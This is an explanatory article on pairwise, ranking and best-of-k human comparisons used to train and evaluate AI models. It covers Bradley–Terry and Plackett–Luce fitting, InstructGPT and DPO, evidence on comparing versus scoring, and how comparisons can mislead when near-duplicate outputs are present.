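# Pairwise, ranking and best-of-k comparisons as human feedback, and what they fail to convey

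## What a comparison query is and how it trains a model

In comparison feedback, a person looks at two or more outputs of an AI system and picks the best or puts them in order, without scoring any of them. The question they answer is called a comparison query. Developers use the answers to train language models, image generators and simulated robots, and public leaderboards use them to rank finished models. The method suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for quality or check the result against an answer key, such as writing a poem, summarizing a text, or finding the right tone for a reply to someone who is upset. People also tend to find comparing easier than scoring. However, the developer wants a system whose outputs are good, and a comparison shows only that a person judged one output better than another.

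### Three formats

Suppose someone types "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" and a language model produces four answers. Answer A explains in two clear sentences that the green pigment breaks down and reveals the yellow beneath. Answer B gives the same explanation at six times the length. Answer C is a vague remark about the weather, and answer D falsely claims that frost burns the leaves.

A pairwise comparison shows a labeler (the person who judges) two of the four answers, say B and C, and records the winner. Four answers make six possible pairs, so one comparison leaves five undecided. A k-wise ranking asks the labeler to put all k answers in order. If the labeler returns A, B, C, D, the developer can infer a result for all six pairs, but these are not six independent opinions because they come from one person in one sitting. A best-of-k query asks only for the winner. If the labeler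 picks A, the developer learns that A beat each of the others but not how B, C and D compare, including whether the labeler preferred the long-winded answer or the false one.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) call pairwise comparison the most common feedback in this kind of training and mention rankings and best-of-k queries as alternatives. They add that none of these shows precisely how strongly the person prefers the winner.

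### Ordinal and cardinal information

The numbers below are utilities, meaning how good a particular reader finds each answer.

| Answer | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 1 on another scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, correct) | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| B (long, correct) | 9 | 3 | 23 |
| C (vague) | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| D (false) | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Both readers rank the answers in the order A, B, C, D. A ranking records only this order, which is ordinal information. Reader 1 hardly minds length and scores B one point below A, and C seven points below B. Reader 2 is in a hurry and scores B seven points below A, and C one point below B. The relative sizes of these gaps are cardinal information. The last column doubles Reader 1's scores and adds five, which leaves the cardinal information unchanged because the second gap is still seven times the first.

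The gaps matter when a developer has to choose between systems. If one system always produces B and another produces A half the time and C the other half, Reader 1 gets an average of 9 from the first system and 6 from the second. Reader 2 gets an average of 3 from the first and 6 from the second. The two readers would rank the four answers identically, but Reader 1 is better off with the first system and Reader 2 with the second.

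### From answers to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher numbers. People cannot supply these numbers as fast as training requires. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two million training attempts per model, but for some tasks they had only 5,000 human answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a reward model, a second network that learns from the human answers and then scores the system's outputs. The system being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input.

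The best-known example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by labelers. They then collected several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from these fine-tuned models, and about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time.

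The team then trained a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They broke each ranking into pairs (a ranking of nine yields 36) and adjusted the network so that the preferred response in each pair scored higher. When they shuffled all the pairs together as if each were separate evidence, the network overfitted, learning the peculiarities of its training examples, after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update prevented this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this grouping as typical practice and adds that it keeps prompts with many outputs from dominating the training.

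In the last stage the policy answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity the policy learns to maximise is not the bare score, however. It is

score − β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

where β is a number the developer picks. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It is there because the reward model has seen mostly outputs that resemble the starting model's, and its scores become unreliable elsewhere. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style the penalty also carried part of the task: labelers judged style alone, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

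The procedure worked by the labelers' own standards. They preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found similar preferences among labelers who had contributed no training data. That test also used pairwise comparisons, so it would miss whatever the training answers missed.

A reward model can also be used more simply, without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one that a reward model or another judge rates best. This is easy to confuse with a best-of-k query, which asks a person to pick the best of k outputs and records the answer as data. Best-of-N sampling is used to get a better output and may not involve a person.

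### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

Turning winners and losers into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The model gives the probability that A beats B as

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

or, in an equivalent form,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B).

The left side of the second line is the log-odds of A winning, so the difference in scores equals those log-odds. If A beats B in 70% of comparisons, the odds are 7 to 3 and the score difference is ln(7/3), about 0.85. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 90% win rate gives ln 9, about 2.2. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The size of a score difference therefore comes from how often the answers favor one option, and nobody tells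 the developer how much better A is.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to larger sets. For a best-of-k query, the probability that a person picks A is exp(r(A)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all k options. Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to fit their reward model to labelers' choices among four continuations of a text. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies the formula repeatedly to model a full ranking. The person chooses the best option, then the best of what remains, and so on, and the probabilities of these choices are multiplied. Suppose exp(r) is 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four answers about leaves, A, B, C and D. The probability that A comes first is 4/10, and the probability of the whole order A, B, C, D is 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3, or about 13%. With only two options, the formula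 reduces to Bradley–Terry, and A beats B with probability 4/7.

In all these formulas, only differences between scores matter. Scores of 0.85 and 0 predict the same preferences as scores of 100.85 and 100, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes the stronger claim that adding a different constant for every prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the penalised objective. If an answer about leaves scores 3 and an answer about taxes scores 1, it therefore doesn't follow that the first is better, or that either is good. Developers set the zero point by hand. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the labelers' own written answers averaged zero.

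Policy training, for its part, takes the differences at face value. Under the penalised objective the ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(score / β).

For the pair with the 70% win rate, the ideal policy at β = 1 multiplies the starting model's odds of producing A rather than B by 7/3. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 7/3 to the tenth power, or nearly 4,800. A small β can therefore turn a moderate majority among labelers into a near-certainty in the policy's behaviour, and labelers never see the value of β.

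Solving the same equation for the score gives β times the log of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant for the prompt that cancels in any comparison. Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

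### Where the models came from

Psychologists needed such models long before computer scientists did. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed a theory of comparative judgement in which a person's sense of each item's quality varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever item seems better at the time. Around the same time the mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed a way to rate opponents from their match results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered his model in 1952, and it was named after them, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts.

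R. Duncan Luce extended the model beyond pairs in 1959. His choice axiom holds that the ratio between the chances of choosing A and of choosing B does not depend on the other options available. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) notes that his theory also gives a probability for every possible ranking. The Plackett–Luce model is named for Luce and for Plackett, whose work on rankings dates from 1975. Thurstone's theory yields exactly Luce's probabilities if the momentary variation follows the double-exponential distribution, a bell-like curve, as *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) sets out.

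Reinforcement learning researchers began using comparisons much later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern field to two groups who independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which most people cite as the start of RLHF, made the approach work with deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games. They could choose a clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair from the data.

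Christiano and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model but assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. They likened the resulting scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the probability that one defeats the other. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough for the harder tasks, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models two years later, and InstructGPT extended it to a wide range of instructions.

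### Present use

Human comparisons are still standard in training. In *Lecture 8*, a set of course slides from 2026, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise data, reduced to one "chosen" and one "rejected" output, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. DPO needs the same kind of pairs, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement than RLHF and more stable in training. Developers no longer rely on human comparisons alone. For mathematics or code, where a program can check the result, they can reward correct answers directly or build pairs automatically by setting a correct solution against an incorrect one. Lambert says human preferences are used where there is no right answer to check.

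Some of the data comes from paid labelers. Lambert puts a typical contract at around 500,000 dollars and says buyers often throw out much of the first batches. Other data comes from ordinary users. ChatGPT has shown people two responses side by side, and image generators commonly let the user pick one picture from several, which is a best-of-k query. It is hard to establish how much each laboratory relies on such data, because very few release their human comparisons along with how they collected them, and "almost everyone" is a well-placed practitioner's estimate.

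Leaderboards are easier to observe. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) ranks language models by the votes of visitors who compare two answers to the same prompt. An early version of its interface also let them declare a tie. The company has since begun selling comparison tests to businesses. Lambert, citing Arena's announcement, reports that annualised revenue reached about 100 million dollars in 2026, within roughly eight months of that launch.

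## Asking for a comparison or for a score

A developer can ask a labeler to compare two of the answers about autumn leaves, or to read one answer alone and score it, say from 1 to 7. Scores in principle give more information, since two scores also show which answer the labeler preferred. Most developers ask for comparisons anyway, largely because people use scales differently.

### What each format asks of a labeler

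Suppose a strict labeler gives the short, correct answer A a 4, and a lenient labeler gives the false answer D a 5. Both may think A is far better than D, yet D has the higher score. One person's standards can also drift over an afternoon. A comparison avoids both problems because the same person judges both answers at the same time. Casper and colleagues add that people often don't know how to put a number on success, and that scoring takes more mental effort than comparing.

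A labeler's scores, unlike scores fitted to comparisons, can also be compared across prompts. If the best answer about leaves gets a 6 and the best answer to a tax question gets a 2, the developer learns that the model handles taxes badly. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, count this among the advantages of ratings, though they note that it is hard to settle on a rating for a complex request such as a poem in Shakespearean style. Scoring many outputs also takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair, since five answers need five scores but form ten pairs.

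An early result in favour of comparisons came from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments with simulated robots. They trained some reward models on comparisons between clips and others on the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The simulator supplied the scores, so the result does not show how well people score.

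### Error and speed with human judges

The argument that scores contain everything comparisons contain holds only if people compare two items by scoring each in their heads. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether they do, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 workers, who were randomly assigned either to type in a number for every item or to pick the item with the higher value from each pair. The researchers converted the typed numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number, and counted a tie as half an error.

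| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
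| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

In every task, workers made fewer errors when comparing items than when scoring them, so people evidently do not compare by scoring first. The last two tasks have no right answer, so their "error" is the share of answers on which workers contradicted each other. The advantage of comparing was smallest for the taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's prose. The times cover a whole task, so comparing may have been faster partly because workers who saw items in pairs had fewer answers to give.

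A lower error per answer doesn't settle the matter, because a single comparison also carries less information than a number. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives better estimates once someone has combined many answers. Suppose n answers are spread evenly over d items, and the random error in a score has variance σ². In the worst case, the best possible estimate from scores has an average squared error per item of

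d × σ² / n.

For comparisons under Thurstone's model, the error has the same form, with the noise in the comparisons in place of σ² and an extra factor that depends on how far apart the items are relative to that noise. Once n is large, collecting more answers or judging more items therefore does not change which format is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) confirms that the choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the items' true values. However, even in the most favourable case, the 2014 bounds place the extra factor between 0.0002 and 80, a range too wide to give developers a usable threshold.

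The researchers also fitted both kinds of model to real answers, repeatedly drawing five workers from each group. For the distances between cities, the estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of those from scores (0.168 against 0.330). The advantage was smaller for the piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and the two formats had nearly equal errors for spelling mistakes. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. However, the team rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the errors, so the test did not measure how well scores capture the absolute level, which is the main reason to collect them.

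### How often annotators agree

Casper and colleagues cite three RLHF projects that reported agreement rates between 63% and 77%. The range includes both agreement between two annotators and agreement between an annotator and a researcher. Two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time, so labelers clearly share some basis for their choices.

Agreement rates do not show how often labelers are right. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each labeler independently gets it wrong a quarter of the time. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair a quarter of people prefer the other output. Two people drawn at random again agree about 63% of the time. Better instructions might help in the first case, but the second has no errors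 to correct.

These rates also don't show that people agree more when they compare than when they score, because they include no matching figure for scores. Bansal and colleagues measured both. In their human data, one annotator matched the majority of three others on 62.7% of comparisons, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. When scoring, one annotator differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points on a seven-point scale. The two figures are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. But a one-point gap is larger than it sounds, because about 80% of the responses scored above 4, so most scores fell in the upper part of the scale.

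### Ratings and rankings of the same outputs

That study mainly tested whether the two formats lead to the same verdict. Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers scored the responses one at a time, and thirteen others compared them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. When the researchers combined three people's answers in each format, the scores implied the same result as the comparison for only 40.6% of the pairs.

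Most of the 59.4% disagreement rate between the formats comes from ties. In about 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Some of the remaining conflict arises because different people did the scoring and the comparing, not because the formats differ. With half credit for one-sided ties, as in the agreement figures above, the two formats agree 63% of the time. That is almost exactly the rate at which one person who compared agreed with three others who also compared. Three people's combined answers should be steadier than one person's, so the format probably accounts for part of the conflict, but this design can't show how much. The two responses in a conflicting pair also tended to be closer in quality. In one such case, the people comparing chose a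 dense response because they found the other dull, while the people scoring marked the dense one down for its density and for straying from the instructions.

The team repeated the exercise on 42,000 comparisons with GPT-3.5 as the judge and found a disagreement rate of 58%. The same model gave both the scores and the comparisons, so differences between annotators can't be the cause. The order of the responses might be part of the cause. The researchers asked for every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the model changed its answer, and nearly half of its comparisons ended as ties.

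The format used for evaluation also affected the results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When people compared Alpaca's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the unselected responses won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the score-trained model 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained model 45.1%. When people scored the responses instead, the gains over unselected responses were 5 points for the score-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model, which is no real difference on 553 prompts. Training on comparisons therefore looked better than training on scores only when the evaluation also used comparisons.

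In *Rating vs. Preference*, Yannakakis and Hallam (2011) avoided the problem of different annotators by having the same people give both scores and comparisons. In their first study, 76 children aged 8 to 10 played short games on interactive floor tiles, scored each game for fun from 0 to 10, and after every second game said which of the two was more fun. A third of the 105 pairs had equal scores. In the rest, scores and choices matched closely, with a correlation of 0.857. Under the paper's formula, about 7% of those pairs conflicted, although the mismatch rate given in the text is 16.6%.

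The children tended to give a higher score to whichever game they played second, but their direct choices showed no significant effect of order. In a second study, 36 adults reported seven feelings about a computer game. There were order effects in the scores for four of the feelings, but in none of the choices. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that scores suffer from order bias. The evidence is fairly thin, since the order effect across all seven feelings together was not significant for either scores or choices, and participants were judging their own experience of a game they had just played.

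Averaging over many judgements may make the format matter less. In *Comparing Likert Scales and Condorcet Ranking*, Sageder et al. (2019) had people both rate and rank options, and combined the rankings with a voting method based on head-to-head wins. The two approaches produced similar overall orderings. Formats can therefore disagree on many individual pairs and still roughly agree on which options are best.

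### Joint and separate evaluation

Apart from errors and differences between people, psychology gives a reason to expect comparisons and scores to conflict. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes joint evaluation, in which a person sees several options at once and compares them, from separate evaluation, in which a person sees each option alone. Moving from one to the other can reverse a preference.

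The standard example comes from Christopher Hsee (1996), who asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays, people who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one, but people who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

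Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without something to compare them with. Few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When people see both dictionaries together, they can easily judge the number of entries, and it outweighs the cover. Everyone in this experiment named a price, so the reversal can't come from a difference in the type of answer, as it could in earlier research that compared choices with prices.

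A labeler who reads the vague answer C alone may not notice what it leaves out, but would notice at once with answer A beside it. If Hsee is right, a comparison should help wherever quality is hard to judge in isolation, and the benefit should come from seeing the outputs together, whether or not the labeler then scores them. Bansal and colleagues collected scores for two responses shown together and for the same responses shown singly. Although labelers gave scores in both cases, the implied winner or tie differed in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ordinary inconsistency in scoring could again explain much of the difference.

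Seeing options together can also mislead. In four studies reported in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia found that people average the information about an option they see alone but add it up when they compare options. A minor job on a strong CV therefore makes the candidate look worse when someone reads the CV alone but better when they compare it with a rival's. If labelers treat text the same way, an extra, mildly useful paragraph would lower an answer's score when it is rated alone but help it win a comparison. Answer B, which is six times as long as A with the same content, would benefit from being compared. The experiments used CVs and product bundles, so the prediction for AI outputs is an extrapolation.

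*On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* argues that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable and that the right one depends on the purpose. In joint evaluation, people may give too much weight to features that hardly affect their later experience of what they choose. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* gives the example of an election, in which voters compare two candidates but afterwards judge the winner alone. Chatbot users mostly judge an answer alone too, since they usually see only one and never learn what the alternative was. But separate scores aren't the right target either, because a reader who sees only the false answer D may be perfectly satisfied with it.

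### Distracting features and model judges

Developers now often have a language model do the judging, and they too must choose between comparisons and scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models as judges, two small and two large, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts, and asked the judges again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the responses and in about 9% when they scored them one at a time. The gap appeared for all four judges and all three kinds of rewriting.

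A low flip rate might only mean that a seven-point scale is too coarse to register small changes. The same researchers also wrote pairs of responses of equal quality, using formatting instructions that a program could check. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties. That result is as consistent with a coarse scale as it is with robustness.

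In a further test, Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed all the instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made only the faulty response more assertive. Judges comparing the two then picked the better response much less often, especially when the other broke only one or two instructions. Judges scoring the responses stayed about as accurate as before. Their scores were therefore fine-grained enough to reflect a real fault, even when the faulty response sounded confident.

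These results concern only model judges, and instruction-following is easier to check than most of what people value in an answer. The human data of Bansal and colleagues show a milder version of the pattern with ties. People called two responses equal in 31% of comparisons, while their scores implied a tie in 41% of pairs. The winning and losing responses in these human comparisons were equally long on average, so there was no sign that people preferred longer responses. A rewriting experiment with human judges would give stronger evidence, because nobody had altered these responses to tempt the annotators.

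### Conditions that favour each format

Comparisons work better than scores when many people with different habits judge outputs for the same prompt and the developer only needs to know which output is better. They suit qualities that become visible beside an alternative, such as completeness. Their advantage shrinks as the number of outputs per prompt grows and as outputs get longer, since a labeler has to keep two long texts in mind. Bansal and colleagues, using GPT-3.5 as a judge, paid 150 dollars for 24,600 scores and 600 dollars for 46,500 comparisons, each asked in both orders.

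Scores are the better choice when the developer needs to know whether an output is acceptable at all, or on which prompts a system does badly. They work best with a definite criterion, such as whether the answer followed each instruction, and with the same labelers judging everything, so that one labeler's strictness affects all outputs equally. The evidence for scoring is strongest when a model is the judge and the systems being tested could win by changing their tone. It is much less clear that scores from human judges resist such tricks.

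For a new task, Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers in each format on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and choosing a format accordingly. This is practical for counting spelling mistakes, but poems and advice have no true values, so a trial can measure only how consistent people are with each other. A developer can still collect scores on a sample of the compared outputs to learn whether the winners are good. Labelers can also mark how strongly they prefer the winner on a slider or graded scale, which keeps the two outputs side by side and records more than the choice alone.

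## Choosing between pairs, rankings and best-of-k

A developer collecting comparisons must decide how many outputs to show at once and how much of their ranking to ask for. Larger queries can give more information per answer, but they take more work, and turning the answers into scores requires stronger assumptions about how people choose.

### Bits per answer

An answer to a question with m possible answers conveys at most log₂ m bits of information on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The average reaches this maximum when all m answers are equally likely and is lower otherwise.

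A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it conveys at most 1 bit. A best-of-k query has k possible answers and conveys at most log₂ k bits. A ranking of k outputs has k! possible orders and conveys at most log₂ k! bits. Survey researchers also use best–worst scaling, in which a person names both the best and the worst of k options. This format falls between best-of-k and a full ranking. It has k(k − 1) possible answers, and each answer determines the order of 2k − 3 of the pairs.

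| Question | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Pairs settled | Most bits per output read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 | 1.0 | 1 of 1 | 0.5 |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| Best and worst of 4 | 12 | 3.6 | 5 of 6 | 0.9 |
| Ranking of 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Best of 9 | 9 | 3.2 | 8 of 36 | 0.4 |
| Best and worst of 9 | 72 | 6.2 | 15 of 36 | 0.7 |
| Ranking of 9 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 36 of 36 | 2.1 |

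A ranking contains less information than its number of pairs suggests. Ranking nine items settles 36 pairs but conveys at most 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from others. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. This may partly explain why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when the team treated the pairs from its rankings as separate evidence.

The last column matters when outputs are long and reading them is most of the work. By that measure, a best-of-4 query is no better than a pair, and a best-of-9 query is worse. Rankings do better, but they take more judging, so they mainly save reading. Someone who sorts outputs by comparing two at a time may need at least log₂ k! comparisons, which means five for four outputs and 19 for nine.

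### Noise and fatigue

Real answers convey less than these ceilings, partly because many are predictable. If 90% of people prefer the short, correct answer about autumn leaves to the vague one, asking one more person yields 0.47 bits on average. Mistakes reduce the information more. If two outputs are equally likely to be the better one and labelers choose wrongly a quarter of the time, one comparison conveys only 0.19 bits about which is better, less than a fifth of the ceiling.

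Longer queries leave more room for such losses. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, point out that people may struggle to produce a full ranking when the differences are subtle, and that fatigue limits how long they can keep ranking. A labeler who finds the vague answer and the false answer equally useless must still put one third and the other last. If the labeler effectively chooses at random, the choice adds one bit to the record but no information about quality.

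With best-of-k queries, chance can cancel most of the gain from showing more options. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied a learner that repeatedly picks k of n options to ask about, receives answers that follow the Plackett–Luce model, and has to find an option nearly as good as the best one. "Nearly as good" means that it would beat the best option with a probability above 1/2 − ε. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of queries in the order of

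(n / ε²) × ln(1/δ).

If each answer names only the winner, large queries need about as many answers as pairs do. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for a learner that has to find the full ranking. Saha and Gopalan explain that a larger query tests more options, but more options also compete for the single top place, and the two effects cancel out. If each answer ranks the top m options, the number of queries can fall by a factor of about m.

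The Plackett–Luce formula lets us check this using Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an answer determines the scores behind it. If all k options are equally good, the Fisher information from choosing a winner, summed over the options, is 1 − 1/k. This is 0.5 for a pair, 0.75 for a best-of-4 query, and less than 1 for any k, so by this measure no best-of-k query is as informative as two pairs. A full ranking adds up the same quantity over a series of choices, from all k options down to the last two. The total is 1.9 for four options and 6.2 for nine, or roughly 4 and 12 times as much as a pair. These figures assume that labelers make each choice in the series independently, which is the weak point of the argument for long rankings.

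### Fitting a ranking

A developer can fit scores to a ranking with the full Plackett–Luce likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of the successive choices. The alternative, rank-breaking, splits the ranking into all its pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, as the InstructGPT team did.

The two methods assign different values to the same ranking. In the earlier example, with exp(score) at 4, 3, 2 and 1, the full likelihood of the order A, B, C, D is 13%. Rank-breaking multiplies six separate probabilities (4/7 for A over B, 4/6 for A over C, and so on) and gets 9%. This isn't the probability of the ranking, because six independent comparisons can turn out in 64 ways and only 24 of them form a consistent order. The other 40 are contradictory, but they still receive some of the probability.

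Rank-breaking can still find the right scores because, under the Plackett–Luce model, each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the same scores. Zhu and colleagues proved that rank-breaking and the full likelihood both converge on the true scores as rankings accumulate, and that the full likelihood has lower variance with many rankings. Their error bounds for the two methods shrink at the same rate, in proportion to 1/√n for n rankings, so the full likelihood gains at most a constant factor. The proof assumes that people follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly and that an output's score is a weighted sum of known features.

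Later work by Lee, Yi and Oh showed, according to Katkuri and colleagues, that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under the Plackett–Luce model if the developer chooses informative outputs to rank. But Lee, Yi and Oh also found that splitting the same rankings into pairs was faster to compute and worked better in their experiments.

Katkuri and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated robot arm. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked camera images by how far the task had progressed. Each round of training used four queries, whatever their size. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

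| Feedback and fitting method | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 4, full likelihood | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |

The standard errors range from about 4 to 20 points, so none of these differences means much. Across three ranking sizes and three tasks, the full likelihood clearly beat rank-breaking only once, with rankings of five images on the button task (26% against 7%), and that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Rankings also had no clear advantage over single pairs, which is more surprising because each ranking of four gives the order of six pairs. Five runs per method could easily be too few to detect a moderate benefit. On the other hand, the rankings came from a model, which doesn't get tired, so the experiment left out one of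 the main drawbacks of ranking.

### Near-duplicates and irrelevant alternatives

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that the theoretical gains from long rankings depend on the Plackett–Luce (PL) model. Under this model, comparisons between pairs that share no member are statistically independent. A developer could therefore put three copies of A and three copies of B into one query, match them up, and collect three independent votes on A against B. The number of queries needed would fall roughly in proportion to k. Wang and colleagues warn that this benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model", because a real evaluator is unlikely to judge the copies independently. Someone who prefers A would put all three copies of A on top, so the query would yield only one vote's worth of information.

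Under Luce's choice axiom, also known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adding other options doesn't change the ratio of A's chance of being chosen to B's. This assumption fails when one of the added options is nearly identical to A. Suppose 60% of readers prefer short answers about autumn leaves and 40% prefer long ones. Given a short answer A and a long answer B, 60% pick A. If we add A′, which rewords A without changing anything readers care about, those who like short answers pick A or A′ at random, so A gets 30%, A′ gets 30% and B gets 40%. The ratio of A to B has gone from 3:2 to 3:4, although no reader's preferences have changed.

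| Data and fitting method | Score of A minus score of B | Implied share preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of A and B | +0.41 | 60% |
| Best of A, A′ and B | −0.29 | 43% |
| Rankings of A, A′ and B, full likelihood | +0.69 | 67% |
| Rankings of A, A′ and B, split into pairs | +0.41 | 60% |

With best-of-3 queries, the Plackett–Luce model reproduces the 30–30–40 split by scoring B, the long answer, above A by ln(4/3), or 0.29. Policy training would then favour B, which most readers like less. Splitting each best-of-3 choice into pairs doesn't help, because a choice of A′ doesn't show how A compares with B. A therefore beats B in 30% of the choices and loses to it in 40%.

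Fitting the full likelihood to complete rankings gets the order right but exaggerates the gap between A and B. Readers who like short answers are in effect counted twice, once when they put A or A′ first and again when they put the other copy second, ahead of B. Readers who like long answers are counted only once, when they put B first, because their second choice is between two copies of the short answer. Splitting the rankings into pairs, known as rank-breaking, gives exactly the right result because A is above B in 60% of the rankings. Rank-breaking is less efficient but more accurate in this example, and it looks like the safer choice for ranking outputs from a single model, which often resemble each other.

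The example adapts one in *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which also works out when best-of-k queries lead the fitted model to score the less popular kind of output higher. The paper assumes that there are two kinds of output, and that each person likes one kind and doesn't care which output of that kind they get. The fitted model in effect compares how often a kind wins with how many places it fills in the queries that contain both kinds. If the popular kind's share of the places is larger than its share of the wins, its supporters' votes are split among too many outputs, and the less popular kind scores higher.

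Suppose the starting model produces the popular kind 80% of the time. By Xu and colleagues' formula, that kind gets the higher score only if the share of people who prefer it is more than 50% in pairs, 60% in best-of-3 queries, 66% in best-of-4 and 77% in best-of-9. A starting model that already does what most people want makes the problem worse, because it fills the queries with popular answers that compete with each other.

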